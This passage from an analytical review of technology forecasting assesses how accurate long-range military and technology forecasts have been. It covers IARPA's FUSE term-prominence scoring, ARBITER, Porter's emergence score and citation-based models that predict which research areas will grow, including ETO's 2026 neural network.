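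Fye and colleagues drew on a larger exercise for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and were able to check 1,055 against later evidence. The scoring rule allowed an error of six years on a 20-year forecast but only 18 months on a 5-year forecast, yet long-range forecasts still did much worse. Forecasters who missed the date were as likely to predict the event too late as too early.

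Kott and Perconti used ten senior US Army scientists to assess the forecasts. The scientists made 637 assessments, at least four for each statement. A forecast counted as right if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, someone was selling it, or armed forces were using it, even experimentally.

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes from these rules. Suppose a writer in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the weapon arrived by the predicted date. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because their rule would require the weapon to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

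Kott and Perconti also excluded statements too vague to assess, which probably raised the score. They treated hedged statements as flat assertions, which may have lowered it. Some of the predictions were easier than they look, since tilt-rotor aircraft, for example, had flown before the first of the forecasts appeared. Without a base rate for such statements, nobody can tell how much of the 76 per cent reflects skill.

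Open Philanthropy wanted to learn from these collections but found them disappointing, and its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives this lack of a baseline as one reason. Few of the original forecasters gave probabilities, and many wrote forecasts too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 could be true or false depending on what "reliable" means. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up on horizons of ten years or more. Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 17 documents and found 761 fit to assess, but Open Philanthropy judged those results hard to learn from as well.

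In all three studies, forecasts were nevertheless most accurate for computing and related technologies. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, while no other field's forecasts were much more than half correct. Fye and colleagues found higher accuracy for computers and robots than for other technologies. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare an average score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the success in computing to the steady gains in capability and falling costs that were already evident in 1967. If he is right, forecasters succeeded where a technology continued along a visible trend, and their record is little indication of whether they could foresee a departure from one.

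These studies also leave out the technologies that nobody forecast, so their scores measure precision and not recall. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, common in the literature on technology forecasting, and warn that failing to predict a technology can be as serious as predicting one that never comes. Kahn and Wiener could have been right about all 100 innovations and still have missed the most disruptive invention of the century.

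### Trend lines against experts

Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, horizon, subject and country of origin. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were more accurate than those from qualitative ones. But forecasts that drew on experts had the most predicted events that happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when.

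The two findings are compatible because a predicted event can happen outside the scoring window. If an expert in 2000 predicts a device for 2010 and it appears in 2016, the expert was right that the device would appear but missed the window of 2007 to 2013.

The quantitative and expert forecasts in this study did not answer the same questions. Forecasters can extend a trend only where somebody has measured one for years, and they tend to ask experts where nobody has, so the quantitative forecasts may have done better partly because their subjects were easier. Open Philanthropy notes that very few such studies can show which factor caused the better forecasts, and it also finds this study's random baseline unconvincing. The quantitative category includes trends in price and performance as well as patents, so the result does not show that document counts outperform experts.

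In War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott has since called for military planners to rely on disciplined, quantitative forecasting grounded in history. He cites his work with Perconti to show that long-range forecasts can be accurate. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, again put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better. But the forecasts they scored were largely human judgement, taken from a news magazine, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, a project by Army officers and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. The result is good evidence that informed people can say which military technologies are coming, but it doesn't show whether fitted curves can do the same.

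Recent AI forecasts cover much shorter periods. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has included predictions for the coming year since 2018. Its publishers grade the predictions themselves, and count 53 per cent of 59 as correct, or 66 per cent with partial credit. Two correct predictions from 2020 were that attention-based neural networks, the kind behind today's language models, would spread to computer vision, and that the chip maker Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Only the first is about technology, so the success rate does not measure technological foresight alone.

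## Forecasting which technical terms will spread

An analyst must choose a technology before fitting a growth curve to it, so the method is little help to an intelligence agency worried about technologies it has not heard of. IARPA's FUSE programme tried to have computers choose the technologies instead. According to the programme's web page, *FUSE*, the work rested on the hypothesis that new technical capabilities leave discernible traces in public papers and patents as they emerge. Software would look for those traces and nominate both known and unfamiliar subjects for analysts to examine.

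### How FUSE defined success

Murdick (2010), in *FUSE*, set out the plan for prospective bidders. Assessing a single technical area by hand took months. The new system was to cover every area within 24 hours, update monthly and give analysts a ranked list. Experts would then judge the areas at the top of the list, and the target was for them to rate more than 60 per cent of these as "high priority for review" after 33 months and more than 80 per cent after 48 months. That rating means that an area deserves a look, which is much easier to achieve than a correct forecast.

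In September 2011, IARPA gave FUSE contracts to teams led by BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International, according to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical Capabilities* (2011). Klavans and colleagues report that the programme's main difficulty was defining success. Besides comparing ranked groups of documents with expert opinion, FUSE tried ranking technical terms and checking how often authors used them later. A computer can count terms without asking an expert, but small counts made growth rates erratic, since a term that goes from one document to three has tripled.

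The programme's scoring formula dealt with this by marking down rare terms. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, describe the version that the Columbia team used. Let r be the average yearly number of documents containing the term up to the forecast date, and f the same average up to the target date, with recent years weighted more heavily. Only documents in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* count. If f is below r or below 1, the term scores 0. Otherwise

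prominence = (1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f).

A term that goes from 50 documents to 100 scores 0.495, while one that goes from 1 to 2 scores 0.25, although both double. A technology that is still confined to specialist journals scores zero.

The Columbia team tested its system on 5,923 terms. For forecasts made from 2003 to 2007, the correlation between predicted and actual prominence was about 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. One success was microRNA, a class of short molecules that regulate genes, whose actual score for 2007 was 0.905. But the team first removed low-frequency terms, because a term that stays rare throughout the data cannot be used to check whether the system would have caught a later rise. This is sensible for a test, but it excludes every technology that was slow to start. The team also trained its model on some terms and tested it on others over the same years,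 so the model learned from outcomes that a forecaster in 2003 would not have known.

### Inside ARBITER

The BAE Systems team built ARBITER, which Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, tested on American and Chinese patents. It works in four steps. Software first reads the full text of the patents and picks out noun phrases that are common in one technical field but rare elsewhere. For each phrase it then calculates some of more than 200 indicators, which fall into five groups:

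- momentum: how often the term appears each year, how many inventors and organisations use it, and whether it appears in abstracts or in the claims that define a patent's legal scope
- the kind of term: wording such as "we used X for" suggests a mature technology, and "consists of X" suggests a component
- relations in the text: whether authors describe the technology as useful, contrast it with other work or give it an abbreviation
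- documents and inventors: how often others cite the patents that use the term, and how influential their inventors are
- novelty: the year in which the term first appeared.

Reading the text has a practical advantage, because Chinese patents rarely contain citations.

Most indicators are yearly series, so the third step reduces each to a single number, either its slope, its average growth rate or its total over the last three years. Finally, a Bayesian network, a model that updates a probability as evidence comes in, combines 30 to 50 of these numbers to forecast the term's prominence three years later.

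Suppose, to invent some figures, that 20 per cent of all terms become prominent, and that a steep rise in the number of inventors precedes 60 per cent of those cases but only 15 per cent of the others. For a term with such a rise, the probability of prominence goes from 20 per cent to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50 per cent.

A steep rise in the number of organisations would push it even higher. But the numbers of inventors and organisations tend to rise together, so a model that treated them as separate evidence would be overconfident. ARBITER's network therefore links some indicators and weighs them jointly.

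The team built separate models for computer science, communications, biotechnology and semiconductors. For English patents, average recall was 0.49 and precision 0.52. (The paper labels only the 0.49, but its comparison with the Chinese results implies that 0.52 is the precision.) For Chinese patents, recall was 0.47 and precision 0.61. The resulting CSI is about 34 per cent for English and 36 per cent for Chinese, well above the 25 per cent benchmark, but recall in both languages is just below the 50 per cent that prospective users wanted.

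Babko-Malaya and colleagues attribute the higher precision in Chinese to a larger share of Chinese terms becoming prominent. Without the base rate for either language, ARBITER's improvement over random choice cannot be calculated. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) reports that no FUSE team fully met the programme's accuracy requirements while it ran, but later models that forecast research areas instead of terms reached its benchmarks in most fields.

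### How much of the forecast was momentum

Babko-Malaya and colleagues ranked terms in English computer science patents by each indicator and compared the rankings with the terms' later growth. Momentum indicators did best. The slopes of a term's yearly use and of the number of inventors using it each had a correlation of 0.50 with later growth. A term's total use over the previous three years (0.47) was a better guide than its percentage growth rate (0.26).

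Many other indicators also looked useful, but common terms tend to score well on all of them. The team therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely an indicator correlates with later growth among terms with similar earlier use.

| Indicator (total over three years) | Correlation with later growth | After allowing for earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Authors describe the technology as useful or in use | 0.37 | 0.199 |
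| Term describes an invention | 0.19 | 0.170 |
| Term names a component | 0.27 | 0.159 |
| Maturity score | 0.33 | 0.134 |
| Citation impact of documents using the term | 0.31 | −0.023 |
| Term frequency in an emerging cluster | 0.42 | −0.057 |
| Inventors' citation record (Hirsch index) | 0.19 | −0.074 |

A term's frequency in "emerging clusters" had a correlation of 0.42, which seemed to make it one of the best signals outside the momentum group. These clusters are groups of patents that a separate, citation-based method had identified as new technologies. However, the correlation vanished among terms with similar earlier use. Signs of practical use held up better, though a correlation of 0.199 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the remaining variation in the rankings. The network still regularly selected document and inventor indicators, so they may help in combination.

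Two further results are relevant to finding disruptive technologies. Momentum was better at predicting whether a term would grow (correlations of about 0.5) than how much it would grow (about 0.2 among the terms that did grow). Terms that had first appeared in patents more recently were slightly less likely to grow (a correlation of −0.15).

### Quantum computing in 2007

Babko-Malaya and colleagues illustrated the system with ten computer science terms, using patents up to 2007 to forecast use in 2010. The highest score, 0.60, went to RFID antenna, a part of the radio tags that identify goods and cards. Instant messaging scored 0.47. Robotics, speech recognition, GPS, the Linux operating system and three others all scored 0.30 or 0.31, a forecast of some growth. Quantum computing scored 0, a forecast that its use in patents would stay level or fall.

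The team found this unsurprising, because the term had rarely appeared in patents by 2007 and the test used only patents. They also pointed to another indicator, the number of inventors who used a term to describe their invention from 2005 to 2007. Quantum computing ranked highest of the ten terms on this measure, and RFID antenna was among the lowest. They suggested that high values on particular indicators may reveal the potential of newer terms.

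This defence is weaker than it looks, because with more than 200 indicators and ten terms, a supporter of almost any term could find a favourable indicator. The indicator it relies on has some independent support, since it measures much the same thing as the invention row in the table above, which kept a partial correlation of 0.170. But ARBITER's overall forecast was 0, and an analyst in 2007 would have had no reason to prefer one favourable indicator to the combined result.

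The forecast may have been right about how often inventors would use "quantum computing". The team did not report how often the ten terms appeared in patents in 2010, and use of this one may well not have grown by then. But Murdick and Klavans note that by 2024 the US government was naming quantum information technologies among those critical to national security. A three-year forecast of a word's frequency can be correct and still fail to warn an intelligence agency about a technology that takes longer to develop.

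### Porter's emergence score

Few analysts have access to millions of full-text patents. Alan Porter of the company Search Technology, who had taken part in FUSE, worked with colleagues to devise a simpler score for the abstracts that a single database search returns. In *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, Porter, Garner and colleagues look for novelty, persistence, growth and a research community. The persistence criterion is meant to exclude short-lived excitements such as cold fusion, FUSE's standard example.

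The method uses ten years of records, split into a three-year base period and the seven-year active period that follows. A term must appear in at least seven records, in at least three different years, and in at least twice as many records in the active period as in the base period. It must also appear in fewer than 15 per cent of the base-period records, and more than one research group must have used it.

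Terms that pass these thresholds get a score. For any group of years, let s be the number of records containing the term, divided by the sum of the square roots of the field's total records in each year. With the active years numbered 1 to 7,

score = 2 × [s(5–7) − s(1–3)] + 10 × [s(6–7) − s(4–5)] + 10 × [s(7) − s(4)] / 3.

Each part compares a later period with an earlier one, and the multipliers give most weight to the last four years. Porter and colleagues wanted a threshold between 1.5 and 2 for highly emergent terms, so they picked 1.77, the square root of pi.

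Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, and a term appears in 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 of them over the active period. Its score is 0.27 + 1.00 + 0.67 = 1.93, so it counts as emergent. If the last year had brought two papers instead of three, the score would be 1.03 and the term would not count as emergent. Databases are least complete for the latest year, so a single missing paper could change the result.

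Porter and colleagues checked whether high-scoring terms were still prominent in the three years after the ten-year window. The averages below are records per term, and the ratio is the later average divided by the earlier one.

| Field | Score | Terms | Last 3 years of window | Next 3 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | above 2 | 29 | 120.9 | 208.7 | 1.7 |
| Big data | below 0 | 505 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
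| Non-linear programming | above 2 | 25 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| Non-linear programming | below 0 | 129 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | above 2 | 70 | 48.2 | 149.7 | 3.1 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | below 0 | 683 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 2.6 |

The high-scoring terms were later far more common than the lowest-scoring ones, but they had already been three to eleven times as common. Their use grew only slightly faster in two fields, and it grew more slowly in non-linear programming, a branch of mathematical optimisation. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the score, like FUSE, probably tracks prominence rather than the emergence of ideas.

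The highest-scoring term for big data, by a wide margin, was "big data", which was already the subject of the search. The list of top-ranked terms for non-linear programming included "novel approach" and "model results", which don't describe a technology. Porter and colleagues warn that small changes in how they merge variant terms alter the list. They put more trust in using the scores to find the organisations and countries that publish most on emergent terms.

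Growing attention to a subject does not show that it will prove useful, either. In *Looking to the Future*, Porter lists hydroxychloroquine among the emergent topics in coronavirus research. The share of records mentioning it rose from 0.2 per cent before 2020 to 2.4 per cent in the first half of that year, but large clinical trials found that the drug did not help patients in hospital with COVID-19.

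Counts of a technical term can also miss early work that used a different name. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, gives the example of sofosbuvir, a drug that transformed the treatment of hepatitis C after its approval in 2013. In July 2011 the PubMed database of medical literature held eight records about it, all under the code name PSI-7977, so a count of the word "sofosbuvir" would have found none of them.

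### The synthetic biology contest

In *Contest*, Porter, Youtie and colleagues (2018) offered the emergence score as a base model and invited others to beat it. Under the rules in VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence CONTEST*, each team received ten years of abstracts from one field and had to predict about ten terms or topics that would be especially active in the following two years. The organisers would count how many records contained each term in those two years and in the two years before, and a small panel would also judge which terms were interesting.

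The contest covered synthetic biology, in which researchers redesign organisms or build biological parts. *Measuring tech emergence* (Porter, Chiavetta and Newman, 2020) reports that thirteen teams entered and used at least 19 methods, including text analysis, citation analysis and the study of research networks. VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence* lists a team led by Jin Mao of Wuhan University as the winner and one led by Shuo Xu of Beijing University of Technology as second. Xu, Hao and colleagues adapted their earlier method for forecasting emerging topics to work with phrases.

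The organisers thought several entrants did rather well. They judged them on the share of each team's terms that grew strongly, the size of that growth, how common the terms were, how useful they seemed and the quality of the model. These criteria can rank teams, but they do not show how much better the winner was than someone who listed the ten fastest-growing terms. The teams received the data in April 2019 and the organisers announced the winners that June, so the two years to be forecast were already over. Anyone who followed synthetic biology could have known what had become popular without looking at the later records.

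Gracia proposes a stricter test, in which a forecaster seals a list of topics and fixes the criteria for judging it before the outcome exists. A topic succeeds if its yearly number of PubMed records triples within three years and reaches 100. Only 1.4 per cent of all the topics he tracked succeeded, but the base rate depends heavily on which topics are eligible. Gracia's detector picked 20 topics for each of six past years, and 85 of the 120 succeeded. Random picks would have given about 2 successes if drawn from all tracked topics and about 27 if drawn from the detector's shortlist.

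That is a large gain over chance, but Gracia developed the detector knowing these outcomes and has not published how it works. He also stresses that the rule measures the growth of a literature, not when it began, so an old subject can pass. He found only one earlier forecast, by Khanbayov and Kurban, that had its criteria fixed in advance and was then scored on later years. Its precision was 27 per cent, twice the base rate of 13.5 per cent, and its recall was 63 per cent. Gracia has sealed six lists of his own with timestamps that prevent later changes. He will judge five of them in early 2029 and the other in early 2030.

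## Forecasting which research areas will grow

Citations can define a subject without relying on its name, because a paper's references link it to related work whatever words the paper uses. Klavans and colleagues sorted the papers in Scopus into research areas and made over a million forecasts for those areas, so their results include the ones that did not grow.

### How the areas are drawn

Kuhn suggested finding scientific communities by tracing citations between papers. He thought a community formed around a problem and had perhaps a hundred members, so one researcher could belong to several. Software that could find communities this way across millions of papers did not appear until 2012. It looks for sets of papers that cite one another far more often than they cite papers outside the set, and it needs no predefined list of subjects.

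Klavans and colleagues built two maps this way. The first, made in 2013 from papers published between 1996 and 2012, has 91,726 areas. The team later added papers up to 2017, assigning each to the area its references had the most links to, for a total of 38.7 million documents. The second, made in 2019, sorts 43.3 million documents into 104,677 areas.

The team measured an area's growth from its peak year to the target year, three years after the forecast:

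annual growth = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years from peak to target).

The threshold for exceptional growth, a result above 1.08, comes from business, where analysts have long considered a market attractive if its revenue grows by 10 per cent. World output of papers rises by about 2 per cent a year, so an area whose share grows by 8 per cent a year publishes roughly 10 per cent more papers each year. An area at its peak in the forecast year qualifies if its share rises by 26 per cent in three years. This is modest growth for anything one would call disruptive, but only 1,177 (4.3 per cent) of the 27,302 areas on the first map with at least 20 papers in 2013 qualified.

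### The score

The team tried ten indicators in a probit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and added them one at a time for as long as each made a clear difference. They kept four:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper recency + 0.100 × change in reference recency + 0.113 × papers in top journals.

- Stage is 1 / (years since the area's peak + 1), so it is 1 at the peak, 0.5 a year later and 0.33 the year after that.
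- Paper recency is the average of 1 / (age + 1) over the area's papers from the past ten years. It would be 1 if they had all come out in the forecast year.
- Change in reference recency compares the age of the works that the area's newest papers cite with the area's own ten-year norm. The team designed it to catch mature areas that have just made a discovery.
- Papers in top journals is the number of the area's papers that year in the 250 journals with the highest citation scores, on a logarithmic scale.

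Each indicator enters the formula as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all areas. In 2014 the top-scoring area in computing was software-defined networks, in which a central program controls the equipment that directs traffic. Its score was

0.292 × 3.47 + 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.100 × 0.54 + 0.113 × 3.12 = 3.80,

and over the next three years its share grew by 45.9 per cent a year. Stage and paper recency supplied 3.39 of the 3.80. Both reflect how recently the area has been growing, so the score is mostly a momentum indicator, like the best predictors in ARBITER. The area's size added almost nothing once the other indicators were in the formula.

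### Results by field

In its main test, the team made forecasts for 2014 on the first map and checked them against 2017. The table covers areas with at least 20 papers in 2014, and the CSI is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Field | Areas | Grew exceptionally | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | CSI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 45.9 | 68.3 | 38 |
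| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 42.9 | 64.5 | 35 |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 42.1 | 62.2 | 34 |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35.4 | 51.3 | 26 |
| Basic physics | 877 | 10 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 26 |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 163 | 33.9 | 50.3 | 25 |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 30.7 | 45.5 | 22 |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 21 | 31.0 | 42.9 | 22 |
| Civics (law, economics, politics) | 4,473 | 155 | 19.7 | 29.7 | 13 |

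In computing, the team flagged about 258 areas, and 111 of them grew exceptionally. The CSI is therefore 111 / (258 + 172 − 111), or 35 per cent, against FUSE's threshold of 25 per cent. Random flags would have been right about 5 per cent of the time, so the team's precision of 43 per cent was roughly eight times better than chance. Six of the nine fields met the threshold, though basic physics did so with only five correct flags.

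Growth tends to be most predictable in fields whose papers US patents cite most. Patents cite the average biochemistry paper about ten times as often as the average civics paper. Klavans and colleagues report this correlation but do not claim that either causes the other. They suggest that popular media and the internet might show early signs of growth in civics and sustainability better than papers do.

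These scores are somewhat better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time, because the team set the number of flags in each field at about one and a half times the number of areas that later succeeded. In 2014 nobody knew that 172 computing areas would succeed. A forecaster could have estimated the number from earlier years, since the overall share of areas that grow exceptionally is fairly steady, but the estimate would have been poor for a field with ten successes.

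The four weights also came from the outcomes of forecasts for 2013 and 2014, so the test reused cases that had shaped the formula. With only four weights and about 160,000 cases, there is little room for overfitting, and weights estimated from 2008 and 2009 were broadly similar, but nobody could have calculated the weights used in the test before 2017.

Leaving out the small areas made the biggest difference. When the team included them, neither map reached a CSI of 25 per cent in any year. An area that goes from five papers to seven in three years counts as growing exceptionally, but such changes are close to noise. The team also reports that no user of its forecasts seemed to care about areas with fewer than 20 papers. Excluding these areas is sensible for a funding agency, but the first papers on a new technology usually form a small group, so the exclusion also removes the earliest possible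 warnings.

### Areas past their peak

The team sorted the larger areas on the first map by the number of years since their peak, as of 2013.

| Years since peak | Areas | Grew exceptionally | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,397 | 967 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 2,379 | 159 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 1,814 | 29 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1,555 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1,464 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1,543 | 2 | 0.1 |
| More than 5 | 13,150 | 4 | 0.03 |

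More than 80 per cent of the areas that grew exceptionally were at their peak when the forecast began. Simply flagging every area at its peak would have given a precision of 18 per cent, a recall of 82 per cent and a CSI of 17 per cent. The formula did clearly better, with a CSI of about 27 per cent for the nine fields in the 2014 test combined, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

Only 4 of 13,150 dormant areas grew exceptionally, about one in 3,300. On the second map, 4 of 10,730 did. Any formula fitted to these data will rank dormant areas near the bottom, so an analyst who relies on it will almost never get advance notice of a revival, such as the return of neural networks after years of neglect.

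However, this result is partly due to measuring growth from the peak year. An area that peaked in 2007 had to double its 2007 share by 2016 to qualify (8% annual growth for nine years). If its share had halved by 2013, it then had to quadruple in three years. An area that tripled in that time would have counted as a failure despite its rapid growth.

Smaller revivals are much more common. Of 47,532 areas that were more than five years past their peak in 2011, 3.9 per cent set a new record share in 2012. Some of these areas are small, and a few extra papers can give them a record, but the definition of exceptional growth still seems to exclude many recoveries that a forecaster would want to know about.

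### Areas with no past

An area that does not exist yet has no publication record from which to forecast its growth. *Tracking and Predicting Growth Areas in Science* (Small, 2005) shows how often this problem arises. Small took the most highly cited 1 per cent of papers in each discipline and grouped those that later papers tended to cite together, repeating the exercise for overlapping six-year periods. Of the clusters for 1998 to 2003, 37 per cent had no papers in common with any cluster for 1997 to 2002. The largest new cluster was about SARS, the respiratory disease that caused an epidemic in 2003. It contained 25 highly cited papers, 23 of them published that year.

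Some new clusters don't represent new subjects. About 20 of the 90 largest came at least partly from special issues of journals, whose authors had cited one another. Small also tested an early measure similar to paper recency, the average age of a cluster's highly cited papers. Clusters with the newest papers had 35 per cent more highly cited papers by the next period, while those with the oldest had 11 per cent fewer. But the correlation across all clusters was only 0.20, so the measure is a weak predictor of any particular cluster's growth.

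The first map by Klavans and colleagues had a stricter limit, because it could not gain new areas after 2012. A 2014 paper that opened up a new subject went into whichever existing area its references pointed to. The team thinks this matters less than it seems, because new research communities rarely form and a discovery mostly sets existing ones to work on something new, as happened with graphene. If so, the areas that will take up a breakthrough may already be on the map, but their growth shows up only after the breakthrough, once researchers have begun to move.

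### The lists for 2014 and 2018

The team also published some of its top-ranked areas, because averages over thousands of areas do not show what an analyst would have read. All ten areas at the top of the 2014 list for computing were at their peak that year, and eight went on to grow exceptionally. The internet of things, meaning everyday objects with network connections, grew by 54.8 per cent a year, and wireless charging for electric vehicles by 20.2 per cent. The two that did not grow exceptionally were the monitoring of household appliances (4.4 per cent) and energy use in mobile networks (−1.0 per cent).

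In the corresponding list from the second map, the five largest areas all grew exceptionally, but only one of the five smallest did. Two of the areas that did not grow exceptionally had no clear theme, which suggests the software had grouped unrelated papers.

The 2018 list, published in 2020, concentrates on AI. Its entries, in order of score, are generative adversarial networks, intelligent fault diagnosis, convolutional neural networks, semantic image segmentation, deep computational models, image captioning, hate speech detection, ReLU networks, few-shot learning and word embedding. Most of these are branches or uses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which had been spreading quickly since 2012. Some were already large areas of research. Convolutional networks, the standard tool for analysing images, had 4,238 papers, and word embedding had 1,831.

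The list does not include the transformer, the architecture from Google's 2017 paper, or the large language models built on it. It does include two approaches that newer ones have since displaced. Word embeddings represent each word by a fixed list of numbers, and transformers largely replaced them with representations that change with the context. Generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other to produce convincing images, have mostly given way to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Both approaches may well have grown as forecast until 2021, but nothing on the list hinted at what would replace them.

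Ten entries are too few to support a firm conclusion. The list covers one discipline and omits any area ranked eleventh or lower, and papers on transformers may have been inside the word-embedding area. Soon afterwards, *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to data from October 2020. It did list the subjects closest to today's chatbots, text completion and neural conversation models, among the five language-processing areas most likely to boom. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model that completes text, so the forecast identified a development that specialists could already see.

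The 2018 forecasts are hard to score because research areas change over time. Murdick and Klavans describe a community on a newer map that, in 2018, worked on editing images with generative adversarial networks. By 2021 it had split into groups working on video repair, biometric security, video compression and the manipulation of the networks' internal representations. If each successor is smaller than the original but together they are larger, whether the forecast is right depends on how the scorer draws the boundaries.

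Alphabet, Google's parent, was the most active publisher in three of the ten areas for 2018, and Microsoft was in another. Growing secrecy at either company would therefore distort forecasts of which areas will grow.

### Better accuracy, and then worse

In *An improved practical approach to forecasting exceptional growth in research* (2022), Boyack and Klavans raised their forecast accuracy from 32.2 to 39.6 across 20,747 research areas. They smoothed the yearly indicators to reduce the effect of any single odd year, and forecast each of 26 fields separately using its two best indicators. If the accuracy figures are CSI percentages and the forecasts again flagged one and a half times as many areas as actually grew exceptionally, recall rose from about 61 to 71 per cent.

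Some of that gain may not carry over to other years. The best two indicators were chosen from 123 candidates, and a field with 800 areas may contain only a few dozen that grow exceptionally, so their performance will be partly due to luck. Boyack and Klavans released data for only one forecast year, 2016, which is not enough to show whether the same indicators would perform best in another year. Murdick and Klavans say that the largest gains since FUSE have come from better ways of grouping papers, not from better indicators.

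The method did much worse in regular use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had commissioned the 2022 work, runs a public tool called the Map of Science. Its users can filter research clusters by whether a model predicts "extreme growth", again defined as 8 per cent a year from the peak. The first model, which Rahkovsky and colleagues describe, used the weights from the 2020 formula but replaced the change in reference recency with a measure of how recent the citations to a cluster's papers were. It flagged the 2,000 highest-scoring of 55,975 clusters.

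When Rahkovsky and colleagues tested their forecasting method on past years, the average CSI was 17 per cent. For AI clusters it was 19 per cent, but it ranged from 8 to 43 per cent depending on the random starting point of the software that grouped the papers. Slight differences in grouping could therefore make the forecasts look excellent or nearly useless. The researchers blame their data, which merged one Chinese database with three others. They could match only about half of the non-Chinese references in the Chinese database, and missing citations make clusters less distinct.

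CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has since reported, in *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, that the model's precision proved to be only about 10 per cent. Its CSI was therefore at most about 10 per cent, well below the 17 per cent in the earlier tests. In the data ETO used to build a replacement, under 9 per cent of clusters grew that fast. If the true share is close to 9 per cent, picking clusters at random would have worked almost as well. The model may still have been useful if the share is much lower.

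The 2020 formula may still have worked in its original setting. CSET had since changed the database, the clusters, one of the indicators and the way it chose how many clusters to flag, and the pandemic disrupted publishing during the forecast period. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. The episode does show that a formula with a good record on one map of research can lose most of its predictive value on another.

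### The 2026 neural network

ETO's replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster instead of four, including past publication counts, kinds of document, the number of international collaborations and the cluster's age. The network learned from forecasts for 2015 to 2022, the latest of which ETO could check against papers up to 2025. ETO repeated the fast-growing clusters in the training data to balance it, so that the network couldn't score well by flagging nothing. ETO also tried keeping the old type of model and dropping weak features, which would have been easier to explain, but the network predicted much better.

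To measure those gains, ETO trained the network on 80 per cent of the clusters and tested it on the other 20 per cent. The network could not do well on the test by memorising how particular clusters turned out, so a good score would mean it had found patterns that hold across clusters.

But the test clusters come from the same years as the training clusters, so the test does not show that the patterns will hold in later years. If clusters with many preprints boomed after 2022 because of the rush into generative AI, for example, the network would learn this from the training clusters and score higher on the test clusters. A forecaster working in 2022 could not have learned it, because the boom had not happened yet. The network has to forecast 2026 to 2028 from data up to the end of 2025, and the next boom may have different signs.

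The test also has information leakage, because ETO last drew the clusters in 2025. According to ETO's cluster *Documentation*, ETO grouped papers using citations and similar wording in titles and abstracts. It also dissolved clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moved their papers into larger ones, so a subject that attracted 30 papers in 2016 and then died out would not appear in the test as one that failed to grow.

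Between these redrawings, new articles join existing clusters. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the map does not capture the branching, budding or merging of research areas. A subject that began after the last redrawing cannot have its own forecast until the next one.

ETO's two examples of predicted growth in AI, vision-language models for robot control and AI agents in space exploration, were already in the top 1 per cent of clusters for recent growth. But the model does more than extrapolate recent growth. In an earlier count, CSET found 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8 per cent a year over the previous three years, and its model at the time forecast extreme growth for only 4,187.

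A stricter test would draw the clusters from papers published up to 2022, train the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2019, whose outcomes were known by 2022, and score its 2022 forecasts against 2025 outcomes. Klavans and colleagues proposed something similar in 2020, using a map built from data up to a given year and then extended one year at a time.

Murdick and Klavans have come closest to testing a model across time, though with a different target. They now predict the average number of citations an area's papers will receive, and they group papers that cite similar earlier work, which lets the map adapt faster when areas split. A model fitted to their 2018 map explained 67 per cent of the variation between areas on that map, and a model fitted to their 2021 map explained 60 per cent of the same variation. This is good evidence of a stable pattern, although the test applied a model fitted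 to later data to earlier data. They consider their model good enough to separate likely high-impact parts of science from low-impact ones, but not precise enough to forecast individual breakthroughs.

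## Estimating how fast a technology improves, and when the trend breaks

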